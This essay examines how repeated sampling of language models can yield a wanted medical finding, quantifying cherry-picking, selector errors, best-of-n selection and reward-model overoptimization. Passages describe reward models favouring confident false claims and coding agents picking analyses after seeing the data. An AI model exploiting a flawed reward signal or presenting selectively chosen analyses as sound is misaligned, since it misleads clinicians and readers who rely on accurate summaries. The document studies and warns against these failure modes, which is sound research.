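In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had models rate 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, for eight kinds of bias. The main options were "low", "probably low", "probably high" and "high". The models received the passages that human reviewers had picked out as relevant, so they did not have to find the evidence. Each model made every rating five times. GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, gave the same rating all five times in 62% of cases,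 and Gemini 3 did so in 59%. GPT-5-mini's five ratings were either all on the low side or all on the high side in 90% of cases.

Requiring five ratings to match is a stricter test than requiring two to match. The published figures imply that any two of GPT-5-mini's ratings would match about 76% to 84% of the time. The study's two human experts gave identical ratings 81% of the time, about as often as the model agreed with itself. Agreement was easy in both cases because the final human rating was "low" for 92% of the items.

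Consistency depended on the type of judgement. GPT-5-mini gave the same judgement again in 90% of cases on conflicts of interest, where it mostly has to check who paid for the study, and in 87% on blinding. On selection bias, missing outcome data and selective reporting, which take more interpretation, it did so in between 32% and 47% of cases.

In the same study, GPT-5-mini's first rating matched the human consensus 64.5% of the time, but at least one of its five ratings matched it 78% of the time. Taking the most common of the five made little difference. Getting most of the possible improvement would require already knowing the right answer, and someone who wanted a different answer could use the same variation to pick ratings further from the right one.

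### When the trials agree with each other

Models are much more reliable when all the evidence agrees. On MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the Cochrane reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this to mean that models struggle to judge the quality of conflicting evidence.

The comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study supported the answer. The 92% therefore mainly shows that when the model had read several studies the same way separately, it rarely reached a different conclusion from them together. The 41% is more impressive than it looks, because a model that only counted votes would have scored zero on those questions, where no single study gave it the right answer. DeepSeek V3 must sometimes have combined the results in a better way, or recognised that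 together they were inconclusive.

The results for reversed abstracts in *MedMeta* also support this. When every source made the same kind of false claim, every model's output followed the sources. Summaries seem to reach the same conclusion when the evidence is consistent, even if that conclusion is false. Repeated drafts would then be most likely to disagree when trials conflict or have borderline results, which is also when readers most need a summary. This is an inference, because Yun and colleagues broke their results down by medical condition, number of trials and year of publication, but not by how much the trials conflicted.

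### Which way the errors lean

If models erred equally often in both directions, a company looking for "the drug works" and a competitor looking for "it doesn't" would have similar chances of finding a summary they could use. Several studies have found that models lean in one direction, but the studies measured different things.

MedEvidence has 284 questions with five possible answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best model scored 62%. Clinicians working under time limits did better, but none reached 75%. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose. They often confused it with "no difference", the mistake Altman and Bland warned about in 1995.

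The worked examples in Polzak and colleagues show this reluctance producing errors in both directions. In one, a school trial compared daily Covid testing with ten days of isolation for pupils exposed to a case. The rate ratio for symptomatic infections was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", but the Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. All 24 models got this question wrong.

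In another example, two studies examined whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of IRIS, a dangerous inflammatory reaction, in patients with a fungal infection. One found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk. The model answered "higher", but the reviewers were uncertain because there were few cases and the people diagnosing IRIS knew which treatment each patient had received.

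A model can also wrongly report a benefit from a single trial. DeepSeek V3's answer was that methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease, because fatigue had fallen significantly on the drug but not on placebo. This reasoning compares each group with its own starting point instead of comparing the two groups with each other, which is necessary to judge the drug's effect. The reviewers' answer was "no difference", and again no model got it right.

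Summaries can also overstate a result without changing its direction. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three ways of broadening a claim: dropping the numbers or the group it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "The drug reduced pain in these patients" might become "the drug reduces pain" or "doctors should offer the drug".

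Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a claim of this broader kind. When simply asked for summaries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such claims in 40, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 in 89. Asking explicitly for accuracy often increased the number, from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those written by human experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

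Repeating the tests did not significantly change the overall rate of broad claims, but changing the temperature did. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. This suggests that cautious wording was often more probable, and that random sampling led the models to choose other wording. Anyone who wants a bolder summary may therefore get one by raising the temperature, without changing the prompt.

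Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, and a broad claim need not be favourable. For example, "The drug does not reduce pain" is broader than a trial's finding of no significant effect in 80 patients. Their result shows that the summaries tended to state findings more firmly, which is consistent with the models' tendency to avoid answering "uncertain" on MedEvidence.

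DeYoung and colleagues found that the medical summaries from their older models were instead "biased towards no effect". This may be partly because most of the meta-analyses had no significant result, and partly because RobotReviewer had trouble with hedged wording. In the risk-of-bias study, GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human consensus in 33% of ratings and more lenient in only 3%. Strict ratings make the evidence look weaker, so a team that relied on them might become too cautious about treatments that work, even if the model writing its summary tended to be too bold.

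## How many samples does it take to get a wanted finding?

A conclusion that a model rarely reaches will still turn up if somebody asks for enough drafts. How many it takes depends on the reporting share, $r$. One draft fails to state the finding with probability $1-r$. If every draft comes from a fresh request with the same prompt, the random draws are independent, so all $n$ drafts fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. At least one succeeds with probability

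$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-r)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of success, someone needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

drafts, rounded up. The shares in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Reporting share | Chance of a hit in 5 drafts | Chance of a hit in 20 drafts | Drafts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 64% | 59 |
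| 0.10 | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 0.50 | 97% | over 99.9% | 5 |

For the invented heart drug, one draft in 20 claimed that it "reduces risk". If that is the true rate, a seller who orders another 20 drafts has a 64% chance of getting the claim at least once more, and one who orders 59 has a 95% chance. At 150 words each, 59 drafts total fewer than 9,000 words, which cost very little to generate.

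The same arithmetic limits what checking a model for false claims can show. If 20 drafts contain no false claims, the share of the model's drafts with false claims could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a share above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 drafts without a false claim.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derived the same formula for models that attempt a mathematics problem many times. It confirmed on 128 problems that the chance of still having failed any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across all problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had success rates close to zero and stayed unsolved after many attempts. The average success rate was therefore not enough to predict what more attempts would achieve.

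### Two readings of a 76% agreement rate

The same difficulty affects the 23.8% disagreement rate that Yun and colleagues measured. Their judge had four labels, but we can simplify the calculation by assuming that every answer either states the wanted finding or doesn't.

The rate then fits a share of 0.14 for the less common conclusion on every question, in which case 21 drafts give a 95% chance of finding it. The rate fits equally well if 48% of questions are coin flips and the rest have fixed answers. In that case, a search would usually find both conclusions within a few drafts on the coin-flip questions, but would never find a second conclusion on the rest.

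| Drafts per question | Questions where the search succeeds, if all have r = 0.14 | Questions where it succeeds, if 48% are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 24% |
| 5 | 52% | 46% |
| 21 | 96% | 48% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 48% |

Here a search succeeds if it finds the less common conclusion or, when the conclusion is a coin flip, the one the searcher wants. In the coin-flip case, five drafts are enough to find almost every wanted conclusion that a search could find, and the fixed answers stay the same however many drafts are generated. An average disagreement rate is therefore not enough to work out how many findings someone could reverse.

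Studies of other tasks suggest the truth is closer to the coin-flip case. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability that a student would screen positive for depression from the student's scores on other questionnaires. They repeated this ten times for each of 2,258 students and counted an estimate of 50% or more as positive. With GPT-5.4 mini, the result varied across the repeats for 23.6% of students. With Gemini 3 Flash and a slightly different prompt, it varied for only 1.5%.

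GPT-5.4 mini's results were most likely to change for students near the threshold. All 47 students with a median estimate within 5 percentage points of 50% got both results at some point, compared with 51 of the 1,497 whose median was at least 20 points away. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that decides whether answers meet grading criteria. About 3% of its verdicts changed over five passes through the same answers, and the model's average probability for each of these was between 0.4 and 0.6.

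The 23.6% counts any change across ten calls, whereas Yun and colleagues' 23.8% compares two answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The vote margins that Yang and colleagues report imply that any two of GPT-5.4 mini's calls would disagree at most 12% of the time. Neither study involved summaries of trials. If summaries also vary mainly in borderline cases, a search for a wanted finding would succeed mainly in those cases.

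A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models asked to pick out the genes that met a threshold for statistical significance gave nearly identical answers across runs, yet some of these answers had no genes in common with the correct list. Resampling cannot turn a stable, correct summary into a false one or fix a stable mistake.

### When to stop searching

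If reporting shares differ between questions, the formula has to average over them, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, do for coding and mathematics problems:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-r)^n\right]$$

Putting the average share of drafts with the wanted finding into the simple formula never underestimates the success rate across questions, but it can overestimate it. Suppose the share is 0.10 for half of all questions and zero for the other half. With 20 drafts per question, the formula gives 64% from the average share of 0.05, but only 44% of questions produce the wanted finding.

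Each failure also lowers the estimated chance that the next draft will succeed. In this example, after 20 failed drafts, the probability that the share is 0.10 is only 11%, so the next draft has about a 1% chance of success, down from 5% at the start. Meir and colleagues prove that a person with many problems and a limited number of attempts solves the most by moving to the next problem after every failure and returning to the unsolved ones later. A company that wants a favourable summary for any of a dozen products could use the same strategy. Its successes would then come from the questions on which the model's conclusions vary most between drafts.

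Drafts often appear correlated only because of this variation in $r$ from question to question. But some drafts do depend on each other. Beam search builds them together, and a model that writes a second draft in the same conversation has the first in its input. If the drafts are near-copies, twenty of them may offer little more choice than one. When a user asks for "a more positive version", dependence can instead make success more likely with each attempt.

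### Changing the prompt

Somebody who gets nowhere with one prompt can try another. If draft $i$ has its own reporting share $r_i$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)$$

Suppose four prompts produce the wanted finding in 0%, 0%, 5% and 30% of their drafts. With five drafts from each prompt, the chance that at least one of the twenty contains the finding is 87%. With twenty drafts from the third prompt alone, the chance is 64%, and with twenty from either of the first two, it is zero. Changing the prompt can therefore produce a finding that the old prompt never would, however many drafts were taken.

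Yun and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they reversed a question's framing, but rewording can matter more in other tasks. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, an audit of ratings by such models, found that all the repeated answers were identical for 71% of prompts. The audit's main measure correlated at 0.98 between two halves of the repeats, but at only 0.53 between different wordings. Someone who only regenerated answers to the same prompt would have seen little of the variation between wordings.

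Raising the temperature can also make a model vary answers it would otherwise repeat. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tested a small medical model on 1,273 multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered 88% of them consistently at a temperature of 0.3, but only 60% at 0.7. Its average accuracy hardly changed (72% and 70%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

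Lowering the temperature does not fully prevent a model's results from changing. In a subset of 400 students, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini changed its result for 15.5% of them at a temperature of zero and 16.5% at 0.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What a selected draft is worth as evidence

A reader who can't see the trials has to treat the summary as evidence of what they show. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply their earlier odds that the trials show an effect by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of seeing the summary if the trials show an effect, divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't.

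Suppose, as an illustration, that a model states an effect in 80% of drafts when the trials show one and in 10% when they do not. For one random draft, and for a search that finds at least one such draft among 20, the ratios are

$$LR_{1}=\frac{0.8}{0.1}=8, \qquad LR_{20}=\frac{1-0.2^{20}}{1-0.9^{20}}\approx\frac{1}{0.88}\approx 1.14$$

A reader might start from a 35% probability of an effect, which is close to the share of significant meta-analyses in the Cochrane data from 2023. If one draft is drawn at random and is favourable, the probability rises to 81%. If the favourable draft was found by searching through 20 drafts, it rises to only 38%, because the search would nearly always find one whether or not there was an effect. The text is the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know about the search will believe 81% when the evidence justifies 38%.

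The selected draft is weak evidence mainly because the reader never learns about the others. If the seller disclosed that only one draft in 20 stated an effect, that would be strong evidence against one, since a model that states real effects 80% of the time should have produced about 16 such drafts. (In practice it would be less conclusive than the formula implies, because the shares vary between questions and nobody knows them exactly.)

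*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, uses a coin to make a similar point. The coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but the listener doesn't know which side. An honest speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the listener treats these as three random flips, the report favours a heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. But if the listener knows that the speaker mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the report favours a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.

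Selection doesn't always destroy this much information. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the highest results from a larger sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on how the data are distributed. A low number is still informative if the reader knows it is the best of 20. Selection leaves little information in a yes-or-no finding, because the best of many drafts is almost always "yes".

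The calculation has a close relative in medical statistics. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the "at least one of $n$" formula to research teams that test the same hypothesis. In his example, about ten of 100,000 gene variants affect the risk of schizophrenia, and a study has a 60% chance of detecting each one. A significant result from a single study makes a variant 12 times as likely to be one of the ten. If ten teams test it and all that anyone hears is that at least one had a significant result, his formula gives an increase of only about 2.5 times. (His text says 1.5, which does not match the formula.)

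Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that Ioannidis's model makes studies, and even meta-analyses, look like much weaker evidence than they are. They are criticizing his claim that most published findings are false, and the arithmetic of searching doesn't depend on that claim. But the draft example has a similar weakness, because it reduces a summary to whether it states an effect. If the summary also gives the pooled estimate and its interval accurately, the reader learns much more, and the number of discarded drafts hardly matters.

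Replication can help with the problem Ioannidis described in a way that generating more drafts can't. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that a finding becomes more likely to be true when other studies replicate it. Each new study has new participants, whereas a second favourable draft shows only that the model has summarised the same trials in the same way again.

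### Stopping at the first success

People who search informally usually stop at the first draft they like. Stopping early doesn't improve their chance of success within a given limit, but it saves effort. If 5% of drafts contain the wanted finding and the limit is 59 drafts, the search ends after 19 drafts on average.

It also makes the number of drafts informative. With the shares of 80% and 10% from the Bayes example, the likelihood ratio when the first favourable draft is draft number $k$ is

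$$LR = \frac{0.8}{0.1}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^{k-1}$$

The likelihood ratio for a real effect is 8 if the first draft is favourable, 1.8 if it takes two drafts to get a favourable one, and 0.4 if it takes three. A favourable summary that arrives on the third attempt is therefore evidence against an effect, although few people who get one would think of it that way. If someone is willing to keep generating drafts until one is favourable, and never reports how many it took, the ratio is 1 and readers can learn nothing about the trials from the summary.

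### Redrawing the analysis

In all of these examples, the trials and the pooled estimate stay the same. But when each run of the model also selects the studies and analyses the data, a new run can produce a different result.

The runs can diverge as early as the screening of studies. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 records twice with the same instructions. The two runs found almost the same proportion of the eligible studies, but they disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. Their review of the social meaning of gaze didn't depend on a pooled effect, but in a meta-analysis such differences could change the estimate.

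Take 20 independent tests of treatments that do nothing. Each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%$$

This equals the figure for 20 drafts with a share of 0.05 only because that example used the same number. Half of the false positives would point to harm, so someone who wants a significant benefit has a 40% chance of finding one.

Repeated analyses of the same trials overlap, so they are not independent. If the runs always agree, the chance of at least one false positive in twenty runs is 5%, the same as for a single run. With partial overlap, the chance would typically lie between 5% and 64%.

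Selection also exaggerates the size of the effect. Suppose 20 independent estimates of a useless drug's effect are each as precise as the pooled estimate for the invented heart drug. On average, the most favourable one will show a risk reduction of about 13% by chance alone.

Real treatments often have some effect, but selection still exaggerates it. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) simulated results based on 18,368 trials from Cochrane reviews. On a standardised scale where 0.2 to 0.5 counts as a small effect, the simulated trials overstated the size of their true effects by 0.10 on average, and the statistically significant ones by 0.21. The 95% confidence intervals of the significant trials contained the true effect only 90% of the time. Adjusting the estimates to account for typical Cochrane results, which pulled large effects towards zero, removed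 almost all of the bias.

Stopping a clinical trial early can have a similar effect. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* explains that trials stopped early for benefit tend to overstate that benefit, because a trial whose results look better than the truth by chance is more likely to cross the stopping threshold. Stopping a search for drafts does not inflate the estimate in this way, because the data were complete before the search began.

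### When a Bonferroni correction applies

The usual remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap a lot.

The same correction does not apply to 20 drafts, because they all describe one test, and writing about it 20 times does not make a small p-value more likely. For the invented drug, the p-value is 0.34 before and after the search. The claim that the drug "reduces risk" is wrong because it misreports that result, and readers don't need a stricter threshold to see this.

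The correction could even hide a real effect. Suppose another drug has a valid pooled p-value of 0.01, and its seller generates 20 drafts and picks the most favourable accurate one. A threshold of 0.0025 would make the result non-significant, although choosing among the drafts did not weaken the evidence.

When each run does its own analysis, a correction is appropriate, but it must count every analysis that could have led to the reported result. Someone who plans up to 20 independent tests and stops at the first success must still divide the significance threshold by 20. Dividing by the number of tests done so far would raise the chance of a false positive to about 17%.

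The full number can be hard to determine, even for the software that ran the analyses. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies AI agents that write and run their own statistical code. In its example, an agent studying the effect of a minimum wage looks at the data and focuses on teenagers because the estimated effect is larger for them than for adults. Even if the agent runs that test correctly and describes it accurately, the p-value will be misleading.

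Some of the agents corrected their own results for multiple testing. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the set of analyses the agents corrected for also depended on the data. For example, suppose an agent looks at 20 independent outcomes of a useless treatment, formally tests the three that look most promising and divides the 5% significance threshold by three. Its chance of a false positive is still about 29%.

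## What happens when the selecting tool makes mistakes?

A research team that wants an accurate summary can still end up with a false one, because it needs a tool to choose among drafts, and tools such as RobotReviewer make mistakes. The effect of these mistakes depends on whether the tool accepts or rejects each draft separately or ranks the drafts and keeps the top one.

### Accepting or rejecting each draft

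Suppose 30% of a model's drafts on some question are correct. A selector passes 80% of the correct drafts and 30% of the incorrect ones, and the team picks one of the passing drafts at random. Out of 100 drafts, 24 correct and 21 incorrect ones pass, so the chance of picking a correct draft rises from 30% to 53%. Generating more drafts doesn't raise it any further, because the new drafts that pass have the same mix of correct and incorrect ones.

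Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a search through $n$ drafts returns a correct one:

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

Here $a$ is the probability that a draft is correct and passes (0.24), and $s$ is the probability that it passes at all (0.45). The fraction $a/s$ is the 53%, and the term in brackets is the probability that at least one draft passes. Only the term in brackets depends on $n$.

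| Drafts | Returns a correct summary | Returns a false summary | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 21% | 55% |
| 2 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| 20 | 53% | 47% | under 0.1% |

With 20 drafts, at least one is correct 99.9% of the time, but the team gets a false summary almost half the time. Adding drafts mostly replaces abstentions with answers, nearly half of which are wrong.

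With a single draft, the selector lowers the chance of getting a correct summary from 30% to 24%, because it rejects some good drafts and has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar observed this in AI agents that fix software bugs. When each agent had one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through a language model reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

To improve a selector, a team should usually focus on reducing how many incorrect drafts it passes. If the selector in the example passed every correct draft, 59% of the drafts it passed would be correct. If it instead passed only 10% of the incorrect drafts, 77% of the drafts it passed would be correct.

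### Experiments with computer code

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling for programs written by language models. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems whose original tests catch only some errors. A model kept writing programs until one passed these tests. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether that program worked. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

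In one case, the task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded the numbers down to integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. A tool that selects medical summaries can also miss important differences. For example, RobotReviewer's "significant effect" label covered both benefit and harm.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This limits how much a weak model can gain from retrying. If 85% of its passing programs are correct and a stronger model gets 90% right on the first attempt, the weak model can't catch up even with unlimited attempts.

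Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts to allow when errors are penalized. They gave one point for a working program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a faulty program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though making more attempts did not itself lower the score. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. By the same scoring, the selector in the 30% example is worth using only if a false summary does less than about 1.14 times as much harm as a correct one does good, an assumption few clinicians would accept for a question about treatment.

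The limit is so low because tasks differ in difficulty. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model based on their measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests pass all correct programs and a quarter of incorrect ones. If every earlier attempt has failed, the next one turns out as follows:

| Attempt | Correct and passes | Wrong but passes |
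|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 15% | 21% |

If the first two attempts fail, the task is almost certainly hard, and a third program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Something similar would happen with medical summaries if models write fewer correct drafts when trials conflict. A team that keeps generating drafts until one passes would then generate most of them for the questions where a passing draft is least likely to be correct.

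The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies in any field where the selector sometimes passes errors. The best number of attempts is harder to generalize, because Stroebl and colleagues found it using short programming tasks and models that are now obsolete, and did not test summaries.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later found related problems in mathematics. People who read solutions step by step found many that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Generating more solutions and selecting among them did not solve this, and models, including GPT-4o, were poor at spotting the faults. A medical summary can also reach the right conclusion by misreading the trials, and a selector that checks only the conclusion will pass it.

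A better model's errors can be harder for the selector to catch. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result of Stroebl and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote far fewer wrong programs, so a program that passed was still more likely to work. Even so, a selector tested on an old model's summaries needs testing again when the model changes.

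### Asking several judges

Having several language models judge each draft works if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93% to 96%, but also that of wrong answers from 51% to 53%, and overall success hardly changed.

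On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Using nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 candidates per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a summary against an abstract. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

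$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would be worth at most 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But medical evidence is often ambiguous too. Using a different type of software may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

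### Ranking drafts by a score

Many selectors give each draft a score and keep the highest. The score often comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

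The mildest version of the problem is ordinary noise. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a draft with score $\hat{x}$ then has an expected quality of

$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

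If the tool's scoring errors vary as much as the drafts' quality does, a draft that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. The top-scoring draft is therefore usually worse than its score indicates, but choosing from more drafts still helps.

Selection lowers quality when bad drafts get a disproportionate share of the highest scores. For the invented heart drug, one draft in 20 wrongly claimed that it "reduces risk". Suppose eight of the other 19 are good, giving the estimate and its interval, and eleven are too vague to be useful. A judge that scores decisive prose higher gives the vague drafts 1 point, the good ones 2 and the false one 3.

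| Drafts | Good summary chosen | Vague summary chosen | False claim chosen | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 72% | 5% | 23% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 36% | under 0.1% | 64% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 8% | under 0.1% | 92% | 2.9 |

Selection works well up to about five drafts because it removes the vague ones. Beyond that, the false claim is increasingly likely to appear in a draft, and it is selected whenever it does. The score keeps rising as drafts are added, so a team that monitors only the score would think it was making steady progress. With 20 drafts, the team has a 64% chance of ending up with the false claim, the same as a seller who searches for it on purpose.

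Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens. If the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, accuracy first rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average score but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With averages $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n^\star$ drafts, where

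$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, $n^\star$ is about seven. The researchers used real reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When more sampling lowered accuracy, stopping early improved it. The theory covers problems with a definite right answer, and the researchers leave open-ended tasks such as summaries to future work.

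Two older experiments directly show quality rising and then falling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Lightly training a model to score higher on a reward model improved its summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The researchers also tried best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 summaries. When they selected on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used reward models.

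Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for answers that a small model scored highly, the large model's scores for the selected answers rose and then fell. They fitted a curve to the results of selecting from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models trained on more data gave better results.

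Average quality can also improve while the number of failures grows. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested 1,000 prompts based on film reviews. As the number of candidates increased from 1 to 32, average true quality improved, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 to 210.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how strongly best-of-n selection changes a model's output. They take the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each text's probability, then average it over the texts that selection returns. A value of zero means that selection did not change the probability of any text.

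The usual formula has a short derivation. For any draft, let $u$ be the fraction of the model's possible drafts that score lower. For a random draft, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ drafts has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection raises the draft's probability. The average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

$$D_{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

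For 20 drafts this is about 2.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is an upper bound, although *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and Gao and colleagues had treated it as exact. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same text twice and scores don't tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different proof.

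The true distance can be much smaller when the selector scores only a yes-or-no finding. Beirami and colleagues consider a model that gives two answers equally often. With 20 drafts, the preferred answer is chosen all but about one time in a million, yet the distance stays below $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. For the heart drug, a rule that rewards only "reduces risk" raises the share making that claim from 5% of drafts to 64% of chosen summaries, at a distance of 1.29 nats.

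A small divergence is usually good news because it suggests that the model has kept its general abilities. However, the chosen summaries may still reach a different conclusion about whether the drug works, while being as fluent and well organised as before.

### Do judges prefer confident claims?

The heart drug example used an invented judge that favored decisive prose, but real reward models have a similar bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengthening words 0.82 and statements with weakening words −1.86. In the human choices used to train such models, people also disfavored hedging, but they did not favor emphatic wording. "The drug reduces risk" would therefore probably score higher than both "the drug may reduce risk" and "the drug definitely reduces risk".

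*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence ratings to identical answers. Reward models consistently scored the version with the higher rating above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested scored a wrong answer stated directly above a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty. When the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Adjusting the models reduced this bias considerably. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting biases one at a time can shift the pressure towards another bias. It also cites evidence that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, so human reviewers may not catch errors the reward model misses.

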